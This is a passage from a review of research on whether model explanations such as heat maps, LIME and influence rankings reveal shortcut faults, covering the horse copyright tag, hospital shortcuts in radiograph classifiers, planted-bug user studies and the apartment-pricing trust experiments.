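where k runs over all the units that feed into j. For example, if a unit with a score of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two inputs, those inputs get 4 and 2.

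The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heat maps often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from one photograph, the classifier no longer found a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled it a horse.

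A person has to look at such heat maps one at a time, which takes too long for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed *spectral relevance analysis*, which groups similar heat maps:

1. Compute a heat map for every image of interest, such as all the horse photographs.
2. Shrink the heat maps to the same small size.
3. Link each heat map to those most similar to it, and use the resulting network of links to sort the maps into clusters.
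4. Examine the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. A large jump from one eigenvalue to the next indicates well-separated clusters, and a person then inspects these.

An optional last step draws the clusters on a flat map. For horses, the analysis found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on a horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. In the other two, it relied on the tag, in upright and in wide photographs. The analysis does not identify which of these are faults, so a person has to decide that a tag is irrelevant to horses and judge whether a hurdle is an acceptable clue.

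The researchers had already seen the tag in individual heat maps, so a second fault is better evidence that the clustering can reveal faults people don't already know about. The neural network needed square images, so the researchers filled the margins of each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For airplanes, this usually produced plain blue margins, and the network had learned to use them as a sign of an airplane. The researchers had looked through heat maps for all 20 classes and missed this. They found it only after the clustering showed that the network recognised airplanes in several very different ways. Changing how they filled the margins then strongly affected the network's output.

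The neural network is also an early example of a fault in a pretrained model. Its developers had first trained it on ImageNet, and Lapuschkin and colleagues then adapted it to the smaller benchmark. They think the earlier training explains why it recognised horses by their appearance rather than by the tag. But the fault with the margins arose during the adaptation, so broad earlier training did not protect the network from every shortcut.

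An object's surroundings can also mislead a model, even when the image has no tag. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them. When the researchers gave it a photograph of a shipwreck on land, it predicted an airplane. To compare classes, they divided the average relevance of the pixels outside the object by the average relevance of those inside it. A high ratio can flag a class for checking before anyone looks at its heat maps, but someone must first draw a box around each object.

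None of the researchers in these examples began by noticing a drop in accuracy. Those who studied the horse classifier expected it to fail on ordinary photographs, but their evidence came from edited images, and they did not report how much accuracy it would lose. Four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, and the classifier could use other clues on those.

Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge that a person who examined the data carefully might have found the tag without a heat map. Their network for playing a pinball video game had heat maps that did not highlight the flippers. When the researchers watched the corresponding games, they saw that the network scored by repeatedly nudging the virtual table. A real pinball machine would have ended the game after a few strong nudges. Anyone who watched the network play would have seen the nudging without heat maps, but the heat maps showed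 the researchers where to look.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) later extended the clustering to ImageNet and scored each class by how cleanly its heat maps separated into groups. A person can use these scores to shortlist classes to check. The method probably works best for faults that appear in the same part of many images. A tag whose position varies between images, or a change in the sharpness of the whole picture, might not form a distinct cluster.

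### Chest radiographs and the hospitals they came from

A drop in accuracy was the warning that the X-ray classifier had learned to identify hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then measured the AUC on held-out images from the same source and on images from elsewhere.

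| Training images | AUC on held-out images from the same source | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources appears to be by far the best on the combined images, but its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Its combined AUC was high largely because it could tell the two hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Across the whole collection, about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from NIH. If one pneumonia image and one other image are picked at random, there is a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, and knowing the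 hospital is then enough to rank them correctly. A model that used only the hospital reached an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues tested this account by changing the training data. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images from the same two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, which made the hospital more predictive of the label, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the held-out images but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

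Zech and colleagues used heat maps only after comparing accuracy across hospitals. The heat maps explained a separate network that they had trained to name the hospital, not the pneumonia networks. This separate network was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heat maps highlighted the metal token in the corner of the image, but on average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Information about the hospital was therefore available in most of the image. The evidence that the pneumonia networks used this information comes from the experiment in which the researchers changed the pneumonia rates.

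*What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* gives a less formal example that is closer to what a hospital reviewer would face. It presents a heat map for a network that detected an enlarged heart. The map highlights the heart, and a reviewer who noticed only that would have approved the model. But it also highlights the word "PORTABLE" and a side marker at the edge of the image. Technicians use portable machines for particular kinds of patients, so these marks can help to predict disease.

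Testing accuracy on outside data can also miss a serious decline when the data include few cases. The Indiana collection contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so although the NIH network's measured AUC there was 0.725, the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.644 to 0.807. Zech and colleagues could not establish a drop on the Indiana data for either of the networks trained at a single hospital.

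### COVID-19 models

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that recent models for detecting COVID-19 in radiographs appeared accurate but failed when tested in new hospitals. The way developers had gathered the training images created nearly ideal conditions for learning shortcuts. These shortcuts included text markers and patient positioning, according to the Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington.

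According to the Physics World article *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*, the researchers in this case also saw performance fall on new datasets before they set out to identify the shortcuts. They used heat maps, manual edits and a method that generates altered versions of an image. Some heat maps highlighted the lungs, as a doctor would hope, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image, so someone who saw only a few could have been reassured.

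*Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts That Could Lead to Misdiagnosis* (Imaging Technology News) reports evidence that several hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, though possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent.

DeGrave and colleagues also argue that testing on outside data is not enough to show that a model relies on signs of disease. Some shortcuts exist at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model could learn to detect the tube, and it would then do well at any hospital where most of the images show treated patients. It could still miss the condition in an emergency department, where patients have not yet received a tube. As with asthma, the treatment makes the data misleading. A heat map that highlighted the tube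 could reveal the problem when a test at another hospital would not.

Researchers can also find shortcuts before deployment without heat maps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect particular image properties, such as sharpness and contrast. If one of these networks can distinguish the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The method found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection of radiographs, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. A heat map shows which parts of an image influence a model's output, so it is poorly suited to revealing a property of the whole image. But the detectors find only properties that their designers thought to test for, while a heat map may reveal something unexpected.

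### What came first

The cases differ both in what first revealed the fault and in how researchers confirmed that the model relied on it.

| Fault | First sign | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers pneumonia risk | A readable rule from another model of the same problem | The asthma term in the 2015 model |
| Copyright tag on horse photographs | Individual heat maps | Removing the tag and adding it elsewhere |
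| Blue margins on airplane photographs | Clustered heat maps, after people missed it in individual ones | Changing how the margins were filled |
| Hospital identity in pneumonia radiographs | Lower accuracy at another hospital | Changing the pneumonia rates in the training data |
| Markings on COVID-19 radiographs | Lower accuracy on new datasets | Heat maps, generated images and manual edits |

In the asthma, tag and margins cases, explanations revealed the fault first, but no one then measured how much accuracy the models would lose on new data. In the radiograph case, researchers measured the loss, but the loss had also alerted them to the fault. None of the five cases is a complete example of what Weld and Bansal claimed, in which a user learns from an explanation that a model will fail and later results confirm it.

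*Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* describes graph neural networks that predicted how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. Because the predictions were fairly accurate, researchers concluded that the networks had learned how the molecule and protein interact. Later control calculations and explanations showed that the networks had largely memorised the drug molecules. Memorising works here because similar molecules often bind to the same proteins with similar strength. According to the review, researchers have often found such faults only in retrospect.

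An explanation is easier to interpret once a model has failed. A reader who knows that a radiograph model did badly at a new hospital will look for anything unusual and may blame the first marking in the corner of a heat map. The same marking might seem harmless if the model had no known problems. Editing images or changing the training data guards against this hindsight, which is why the horse tag case is more convincing than a heat map alone.

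The blue margins alone show that explanations can reveal a fault that held-out accuracy had hidden and that nobody was looking for. But case reports are weak evidence of how often this happens. Researchers have much more reason to publish a striking fault than an inspection that found nothing, even if the model later failed. Ten published discoveries could mean that reviewers found ten faults out of eleven, or ten out of a thousand.

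The people in these cases were also unusually likely to find faults. They were mostly machine learning specialists with time to investigate, and several already suspected a problem. Yet even they overlooked the blue margins. Zech and colleagues likewise had to go through the images themselves to discover that one department's scanner stored radiographs with inverted colours, which a network had used to separate departments with 100% accuracy. A doctor or developer with less time and no suspicion would probably miss more. To measure how much more, researchers need models whose faults they already know, so that they can count the ones reviewers miss.

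## Experiments with faults planted on purpose

### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the best-known experiment with a planted fault, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression on activations from an early layer of a network Google had already trained. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal.

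The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, and the classifier got a husky in snow and a wolf without snow wrong. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same photographs with LIME explanations and repeated the questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

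| Response | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named the snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped students identify the snow, since the number who named it doubled. The drop in trust is harder to interpret because the same students answered both times, and no comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations. People who are asked a question twice may also think they missed something the first time.

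Of the 27 students, 17 distrusted the classifier before they saw any explanation, possibly because of the two errors. The classifier would have made no such errors on held-out photographs chosen in the same way as the training set, because every wolf would have stood in snow. The students also never judged a sound classifier, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would lower trust in one too.

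Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger version with separate groups of online participants. Everyone first studied photographs with the classifier's predictions. Six groups also saw heat maps, made with a different method for each group, and one group saw no explanation. A control group saw maps of the regions that stand out visually in each photograph. These look like heat maps but contain no information about the classifier.

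All the participants then predicted the classifier's output on new photographs, this time without explanations. A participant could do this well only by having learned the classifier's rule. The researchers summarised the results as

utility = (accuracy of people who trained with the explanation) / (accuracy of people who trained without one),

combined over three sessions. A utility above 1 means that the explanation helped. In all, 1,150 people took part, and each group had 30 participants per task after the researchers had excluded uncooperative ones.

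| Shown during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | ImageNet errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visually prominent regions (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

For wolves and huskies, the best method was Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network. In the last session, participants who had trained with it predicted the classifier's output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had seen no explanation and the 50% expected from guessing. The control maps did not help, so the benefit came from information about the classifier and not just from having something extra to look at. This removes the main doubt about the 2016 experiment,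 although the study did not test LIME.

The results of the other two tasks were less encouraging. In the leaves task, where a model sorted plant leaves into categories that are hard for non-experts, every method helped a little. In the ImageNet task, participants tried to work out when a strong classifier went wrong, using photographs of which it had mislabelled half. No method did better than the predictions alone, and most did slightly worse. Of the three tasks, this one is the closest to noticing the failures of a generally good model.

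Fel (2024) concludes in *Sparks of Explainability* that heat maps are good enough to identify a bias in a simple setting but ineffective in complex ones. One possible reason he gives is that a heat map shows where the important pixels are but not what the model detected there. Selecting better heat maps may also be difficult, because Colin and colleagues found that the usual measures of faithfulness, such as how much removing the highlighted pixels lowers the output, did not predict which methods would be useful to people.

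Concept-based explanations, which are meant to show what the model detected, do not always help. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the same measure of utility, with 465 participants, to compare their method, *VisionLogic*, with ACE and CRAFT, two established methods that search a model for recurring visual patterns. On wolves and huskies, ACE had a utility of 1.01, practically no benefit. On two other pairs of animals, participants who had trained with ACE predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately in every session than those who had seen no explanation. VisionLogic did better than ACE and CRAFT on all three pairs, and the difference was statistically significant on two.

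### Choosing between two classifiers

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues compared explanations directly with held-out accuracy. They took the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" and trained a second version after removing many of the words that would not generalise. They collected 819 web pages about Christianity and 819 about atheism to test how each version performed outside the newsgroup data.

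| Classifier | Held-out newsgroup posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who relied on held-out accuracy would choose the wrong classifier. The participants were online workers with a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. They saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with up to six words highlighted in each. They then chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. The researchers tried four combinations of explanation method and way of selecting posts, with 100 participants for each. Participants were good at choosing the better classifier under all four combinations.

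Unlike the published case reports, this experiment used data from another source to confirm which classifier was worse. The result still overstates what a reviewer could do alone, because participants chose between two classifiers, one of which the researchers had already repaired. A reviewer usually has a single model and no repaired copy to compare it with. The shortcut was also easy to recognise, because it consisted of words that anyone can see are irrelevant to religion. No group chose using only the posts and predictions, so the experiment does not show how much the explanations helped.

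The selection of posts made a clear difference. A reviewer can read only a few explanations, and a shortcut that affects few inputs may not appear in any of them. About a fifth of the horse photographs, for example, had a copyright tag, so a random sample of six heat maps would include no tagged photographs 26% of the time. If only one photograph in 50 had the tag, that figure would be 89%.

Ribeiro and colleagues therefore choose a set V of explanations that covers as many important words as possible. If Wᵢⱼ is the weight of word j in explanation i, the importance of the word is

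Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|),

and the value of V is the sum of Iⱼ over all words that appear in at least one of its explanations. Finding the best set is computationally hard. Adding whichever explanation increases the total most, one at a time, is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value. Participants who saw sets chosen in this way picked the better classifier more often than those who saw random ones.

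Other participants repaired the original classifier by marking words they thought it should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took less than 11 minutes in total, the classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages, which the participants did not know existed. The words they marked were therefore among those that had stopped the classifier from generalising.

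### Four kinds of bug

A shortcut is only one kind of fault a model can have. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers and tested a wide range of attribution methods on them.

| Bug | How the researchers created it | What the heat maps looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest | They generally marked the background |
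| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | Maps for mislabelled images looked much the same as after training with correct labels |
| Damaged weights | Reset a trained network's layers to random values, starting at the top | Some methods gave almost unchanged maps |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on digits, animals or general photographs | Maps could resemble those of a model trained on clothing |

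The classifier with the planted shortcut did use it. When shown pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal, it still assigned the label that went with the background 97% of the time. To check whether heat maps revealed this, the researchers compared each one with two ideal maps. One marked the whole background evenly, and the other weighted the background by how the heat map looked when the animal was absent. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the weighted map. Against the even map, most scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two scored below 0.1. The heat maps did contain evidence of the shortcut, but how strong it looks depends on which ideal map is used.

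Some widely used methods, including Guided Backpropagation and some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, produced nearly the same maps as before when the researchers reset the weights in the upper layers. A user can therefore infer little from such maps about what those layers have learned.

Maps for unfamiliar inputs looked more normal than they were. With the plain gradient method, a model trained on digits and a model trained on clothing produced maps of the same clothes with a similarity of 0.70. But the rank correlation between their pixel scores was 0.001, so the two rankings of which pixels mattered most were almost unrelated. A computer could detect this difference, but only by comparing the map with one from a model trained on clothing, and anyone who has that model can use it instead.

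The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers of dog breeds. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. The participants saw photographs with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The versions included one with no bug and one that had learned a different background for each breed, such as a highway for pugs and sand dunes for Newfoundlands.

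Participants firmly rejected models with reset weights or random training labels, as well as a model applied to breeds it had never seen. Their main reason was that the predictions were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the heat maps. An explanation adds little when people can already see that a label is wrong, such as when a beagle is labelled a pug. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely more on heat maps in subjects they know less about.

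The shortcut model was harder to judge, and its ratings depended on the type of heat map.

| Heat map | Mean rating of the model with no bug | Mean rating of the shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With the gradient and SmoothGrad, participants rated the shortcut model well below the sound one, but with Integrated Gradients they rated it slightly higher. For all three methods, most participants said the shortcut model's heat maps did not highlight what they had expected, yet some of them still recommended the model.

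Every participant saw heat maps, so these ratings do not show what people would have decided without them. The planted backgrounds were visible in the photographs, so a participant who saw a series of pugs on highways might have become suspicious anyway.

### Shortcuts that nobody mentioned

The 2020 experiments tested whether heat maps mark a shortcut researchers already know about. A reviewer checking a new model usually doesn't know what shortcut to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case with three shortcuts: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. They planted each shortcut in one class of each of three datasets. The datasets were hand radiographs labelled by stage of bone development, knee radiographs labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs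 of dogs.

They first confirmed that a model had learned the shortcut. If c is the planted signal, j is the class it goes with, and x + c is image x with the signal added, the *spurious score* is

P(f(x + c) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j).

The spurious score is the chance that adding the signal switches the prediction to class j. In the wheat example, suppose someone digitally places grey cloth behind 100 leaves that the model considers healthy, and it now labels 93 of them rusty. Its spurious score for cloth is 0.93. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as having the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores for all three signals were below 0.1 in every class.

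They then compared the explanations of the two kinds of model. Let E(f, x) be the explanation of model f's output for image x, and let S be a measure of similarity. The shortcut model is fₛ and the normal one is fₙ. An image with the signal is xₛ, and the same image without it is xₙ. G is an ideal explanation that marks only the signal. The three measures are:

- **Known-signal detection**, S(E(fₛ, xₛ), G). A high value means that the explanation marks the shortcut when it is present.
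- **Cause for concern**, S(E(fₛ, xₙ), E(fₙ, xₙ)). A high value is bad, because on images without the signal the shortcut model's explanations then look like a normal model's.
- **False alarm**, S(E(fₙ, xₛ), E(fₛ, xₛ)). A high value is also bad, because a normal model's explanations then look like those of a model with the shortcut.

For the plain gradient method, the results were as follows.

| Measure | Hand radiographs, tag | Dogs, tag | Hand radiographs, blur |
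|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

The heat maps marked the tag moderately well but largely missed the blur, even though the researchers knew the blur was there. The maps also tended to mark the tag when the model ignored it. For tagged dogs, the normal model's gradient maps were more similar to the ideal map of the tag (0.76) than the shortcut model's were (0.71). Someone who saw a highlighted tag could not safely conclude that the model relied on it.

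Adebayo and colleagues take the cause-for-concern values as evidence that heat maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut, but the values are hard to read that way. By their own rule of thumb, a similarity between 0.2 and 0.4 is weak, so the two models' maps for untagged radiographs looked rather different. Still, a reviewer would have had no normal model for comparison, and the difference would not have indicated a tag. It would help to know how similar the maps are for two normal models that differ only in their random seeds.

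The measure also assumes that the reviewer sees only images without the shortcut. In practice, held-out data contain it as often as the training data do, so a reviewer who looks through them will probably come across it, but may or may not recognise it as a problem.

Concept scores had a different weakness, which is that a user has to think of the shortcut before the method can detect it. When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores showed that the model relied on it. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no statistically significant difference between the shortcut model and the normal one.

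The third type of explanation ranks training examples by influence, meaning how much the model's error on a given input would change if the example had more weight in training. For a tagged radiograph, the shortcut model's most influential examples were more often tagged. But a common quality check for these rankings is the share of top examples that belong to the same class as the input. That share was higher when the model had learned the shortcut, so a reviewer who relied on it would become more confident in the worse model.

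In the human part of the study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a model for deployment, again from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, concept scores, influential training examples or only the predictions.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
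|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

These are median ratings. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for participants who had not been told, because none led those participants to clearly reject the shortcut model. Even among participants who had been told, only those given concept scores rejected it.

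Clear rejection is a demanding standard, though, and explanations did make people more hesitant about the shortcut model. Among participants who had not been told about the shortcut, its median rating was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with each of the three types of explanation. The researchers report all three differences as statistically significant. With influential examples, this may just have been general caution, since the normal model's median rating was also 3. With SmoothGrad and concept scores, the normal model's median stayed at 4.

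Whether a drop from 4 to 3 is enough depends on how a hospital decides to release a model. If every reviewer must approve the model, an undecided reviewer could delay its release until someone has run more tests. If the hospital releases any model that nobody rejects, all the shortcut models in this study would probably go into use.

### Information that people do not see

A reviewer may miss a shortcut because the explanation contains no trace of it, or because the trace is hard to recognise. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the human reviewer with a second classifier, which receives one explanation at a time and predicts whether the explained model has a shortcut.

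The idea comes from information theory. Let Y record whether a model has the shortcut, with both cases equally likely. Before seeing an explanation, a reader has one bit of uncertainty about Y. The lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

1 − D(P₀, P₁),

where P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of explanations from normal and shortcut models, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In practice, the second classifier is seldom good enough for its loss to be a reliable estimate of D, so Cardozo and colleagues report its accuracy instead. An accuracy of 0.5 means that it found no useful information.

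The experiments used images of simple computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise planted as a shortcut. For each shortcut, 100 models were trained with it and 100 without. The second classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested on those from the other 30.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (Integrated Gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
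| Influential examples | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

The ranges cover the three shortcuts. On the 3D shapes, heat maps identified the shortcut models almost perfectly, even for images from another class that did not contain the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heat maps that would alert a person.

They also criticise the three measures from the 2022 study. In a test with artificial heat maps for the flat shapes, a perfect set scored 1.000 on known-signal detection and a set of pure noise scored 0.965. The second classifier separated the two much more clearly, with an accuracy of 0.82 for the perfect set and 0.51 for the noise. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the similarity index probably depends heavily on how the maps are prepared. This is some reason for caution about their similarity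 values, but it doesn't affect their participants' ratings.

The scores do not contradict the human result either, because they show only that explanations can contain information about a shortcut. The participants' ratings measure whether people can use that information, and Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often cannot perceive it.

It is also doubtful that the shortcut was unknown. The second classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had sorted by whether they had a shortcut, and the test used new models with that same shortcut. A developer who could build such a collection would already know what to look for, and could add the stripe to some images and count how many predictions change. A stronger test would train the second classifier on models that use squares or stripes, then test it on models that use noise.

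A further comparison could test whether the explanations are necessary by giving a classifier only the original model's output probabilities. This classifier might also detect the shortcut, since learning the shortcut may affect those probabilities too. If it did equally well, heat maps would have no advantage over the confidence score, which takes much less computation. Still, a program that analyses thousands of explanations might detect patterns that no person would, so the failure of human readers does not rule out automatic monitoring.

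### From looking to testing

Calculating the spurious score doesn't require an explanation, and the score works even for a blurred background, where heat maps worked poorly. But someone first has to name a cue, and an explanation can suggest one.

The method in VisionLogic uses heat maps to suggest regions of an image and then tests them. It looks at the features that feed into the network's final layer, where each feature is one number, and proceeds as follows:

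1. Rank the features by how much each contributes to the predicted class, and keep adding features from the top until they are enough to reproduce the prediction.
2. For each selected feature and class, set a threshold at which the feature counts as active.
3. Use a heat map for that feature to propose a region of the image, then blur the region and run the network again.
4. Accept the region if the feature is no longer active. Otherwise, enlarge the region and repeat the test.
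5. Compare the accepted regions across many images, so that a person can recognise what they have in common.

The heat map only guides the search, and a region counts as evidence only if blurring it switches the feature off. This protects against some of the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found, where a heat map marked a tag that the model did not use. The number of features to check per image is also manageable, with a median between one and seven in the four networks that Geng and colleagues examined.

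The features can be hard to name, however. In 534 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, one network had the same feature selected for at least 1% of the images, and that feature may correspond to different things in different classes. The test also shows only that a region affects a feature inside the model, so a person must still judge whether the region is a legitimate clue, as with the hurdles in the horse photographs.

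Methods that propose regions will also overlook some shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues tried the image segmentation that ACE uses to find its candidates. It isolated the hospital tag in only a quarter of the images they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. The test in VisionLogic could even mislead when a model has learned to use blur, since blurring a region might add the signal the model relies on.

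Influential training examples may also suggest shortcuts to test for. In an exploratory test on 50 images with a planted background, Adebayo and colleagues found in 2020 that 91% of the most influential 1% of training examples also had planted backgrounds. A person who sees dozens of birds against the same sky may well think to test whether the model relies on the sky. But the method only works if the starting image contains the shortcut and someone finds the repetition strange enough to investigate.

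## Experiments with people who decide with a model's help

In most of the planted-fault experiments, participants judged a model as a whole, but a doctor or a house buyer usually has to decide about a single case. To test whether explanations help with such decisions, researchers can show people the same predictions with and without explanations and compare their answers with the correct ones.

### The one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

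In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Most of the estimates were for apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms.

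The first experiment had 1,250 participants and a two-by-two design. The model used either two features or all eight, and participants either saw its formula or saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. The two-feature formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The eight-feature formula kept these three numbers and added terms for the other six features. The researchers chose apartments for which, with one exception, the two formulas gave the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model, not from what it predicted.

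Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each. They then worked through twelve new ones without learning the prices. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

The first ten test apartments were ordinary. The eleventh was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000. The twelfth was an invented apartment of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. The model would price the same apartment at $816,000 if it had one bathroom.

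The model overprices this apartment because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. The rule works reasonably well on ordinary apartments, where extra bathrooms usually come with extra bedrooms. Among the 20 ordinary apartments in the experiment, all five with two bathrooms had two or three bedrooms. An apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom is very different from all 20, so there is little evidence that the rule works for it.

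Participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it in roughly the sense that Weld and Bansal had in mind. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants.

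On the three-bathroom apartment, every group with a model gave higher estimates than the group without one. Participants who had seen a formula stayed closer to the model's $1.5 million prediction than those who had not, so they corrected the model's mistake less. This difference was statistically significant but small. The published test statistics imply that the difference averaged about $37,000, while individual answers had a standard deviation of about $200,000.

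The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The formula again made people correct the mistake less. The difference was about $6,700 on a prediction of $150,000, which is proportionally nearly twice as large as in the first experiment.

The evidence from the two-bathroom apartment is weaker. In both experiments, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction. But in an unplanned comparison with the actual sale price, people who had seen the formula made larger errors. The two measures should mostly agree, because an estimate between the sale price and the prediction can get closer to one only by moving away from the other. The evidence is clearer that people with a model made larger errors on this apartment than people without one.

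### Why the formula got in the way

The third experiment changed the order by having a thousand new participants estimate the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. They then saw the model's predictions and revised their estimates, with their first guesses still on the screen. This time, people who saw the model's formula corrected its predictions for both unusual apartments about as well as people who didn't.

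The researchers had designed this experiment to measure how much people changed their minds. If u₁ is a person's first estimate, m the model's prediction and u₂ the final estimate, then

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

Someone who first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-feature formula and people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula.

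Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why guessing first might have helped people correct the mistakes. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess of the model's prediction on the screen when they gave their final estimate. Those with the formula had guessed the prediction well, so their guesses were much too high for the unusual apartments. Participants without the formula seem to have assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, and their guesses were lower.

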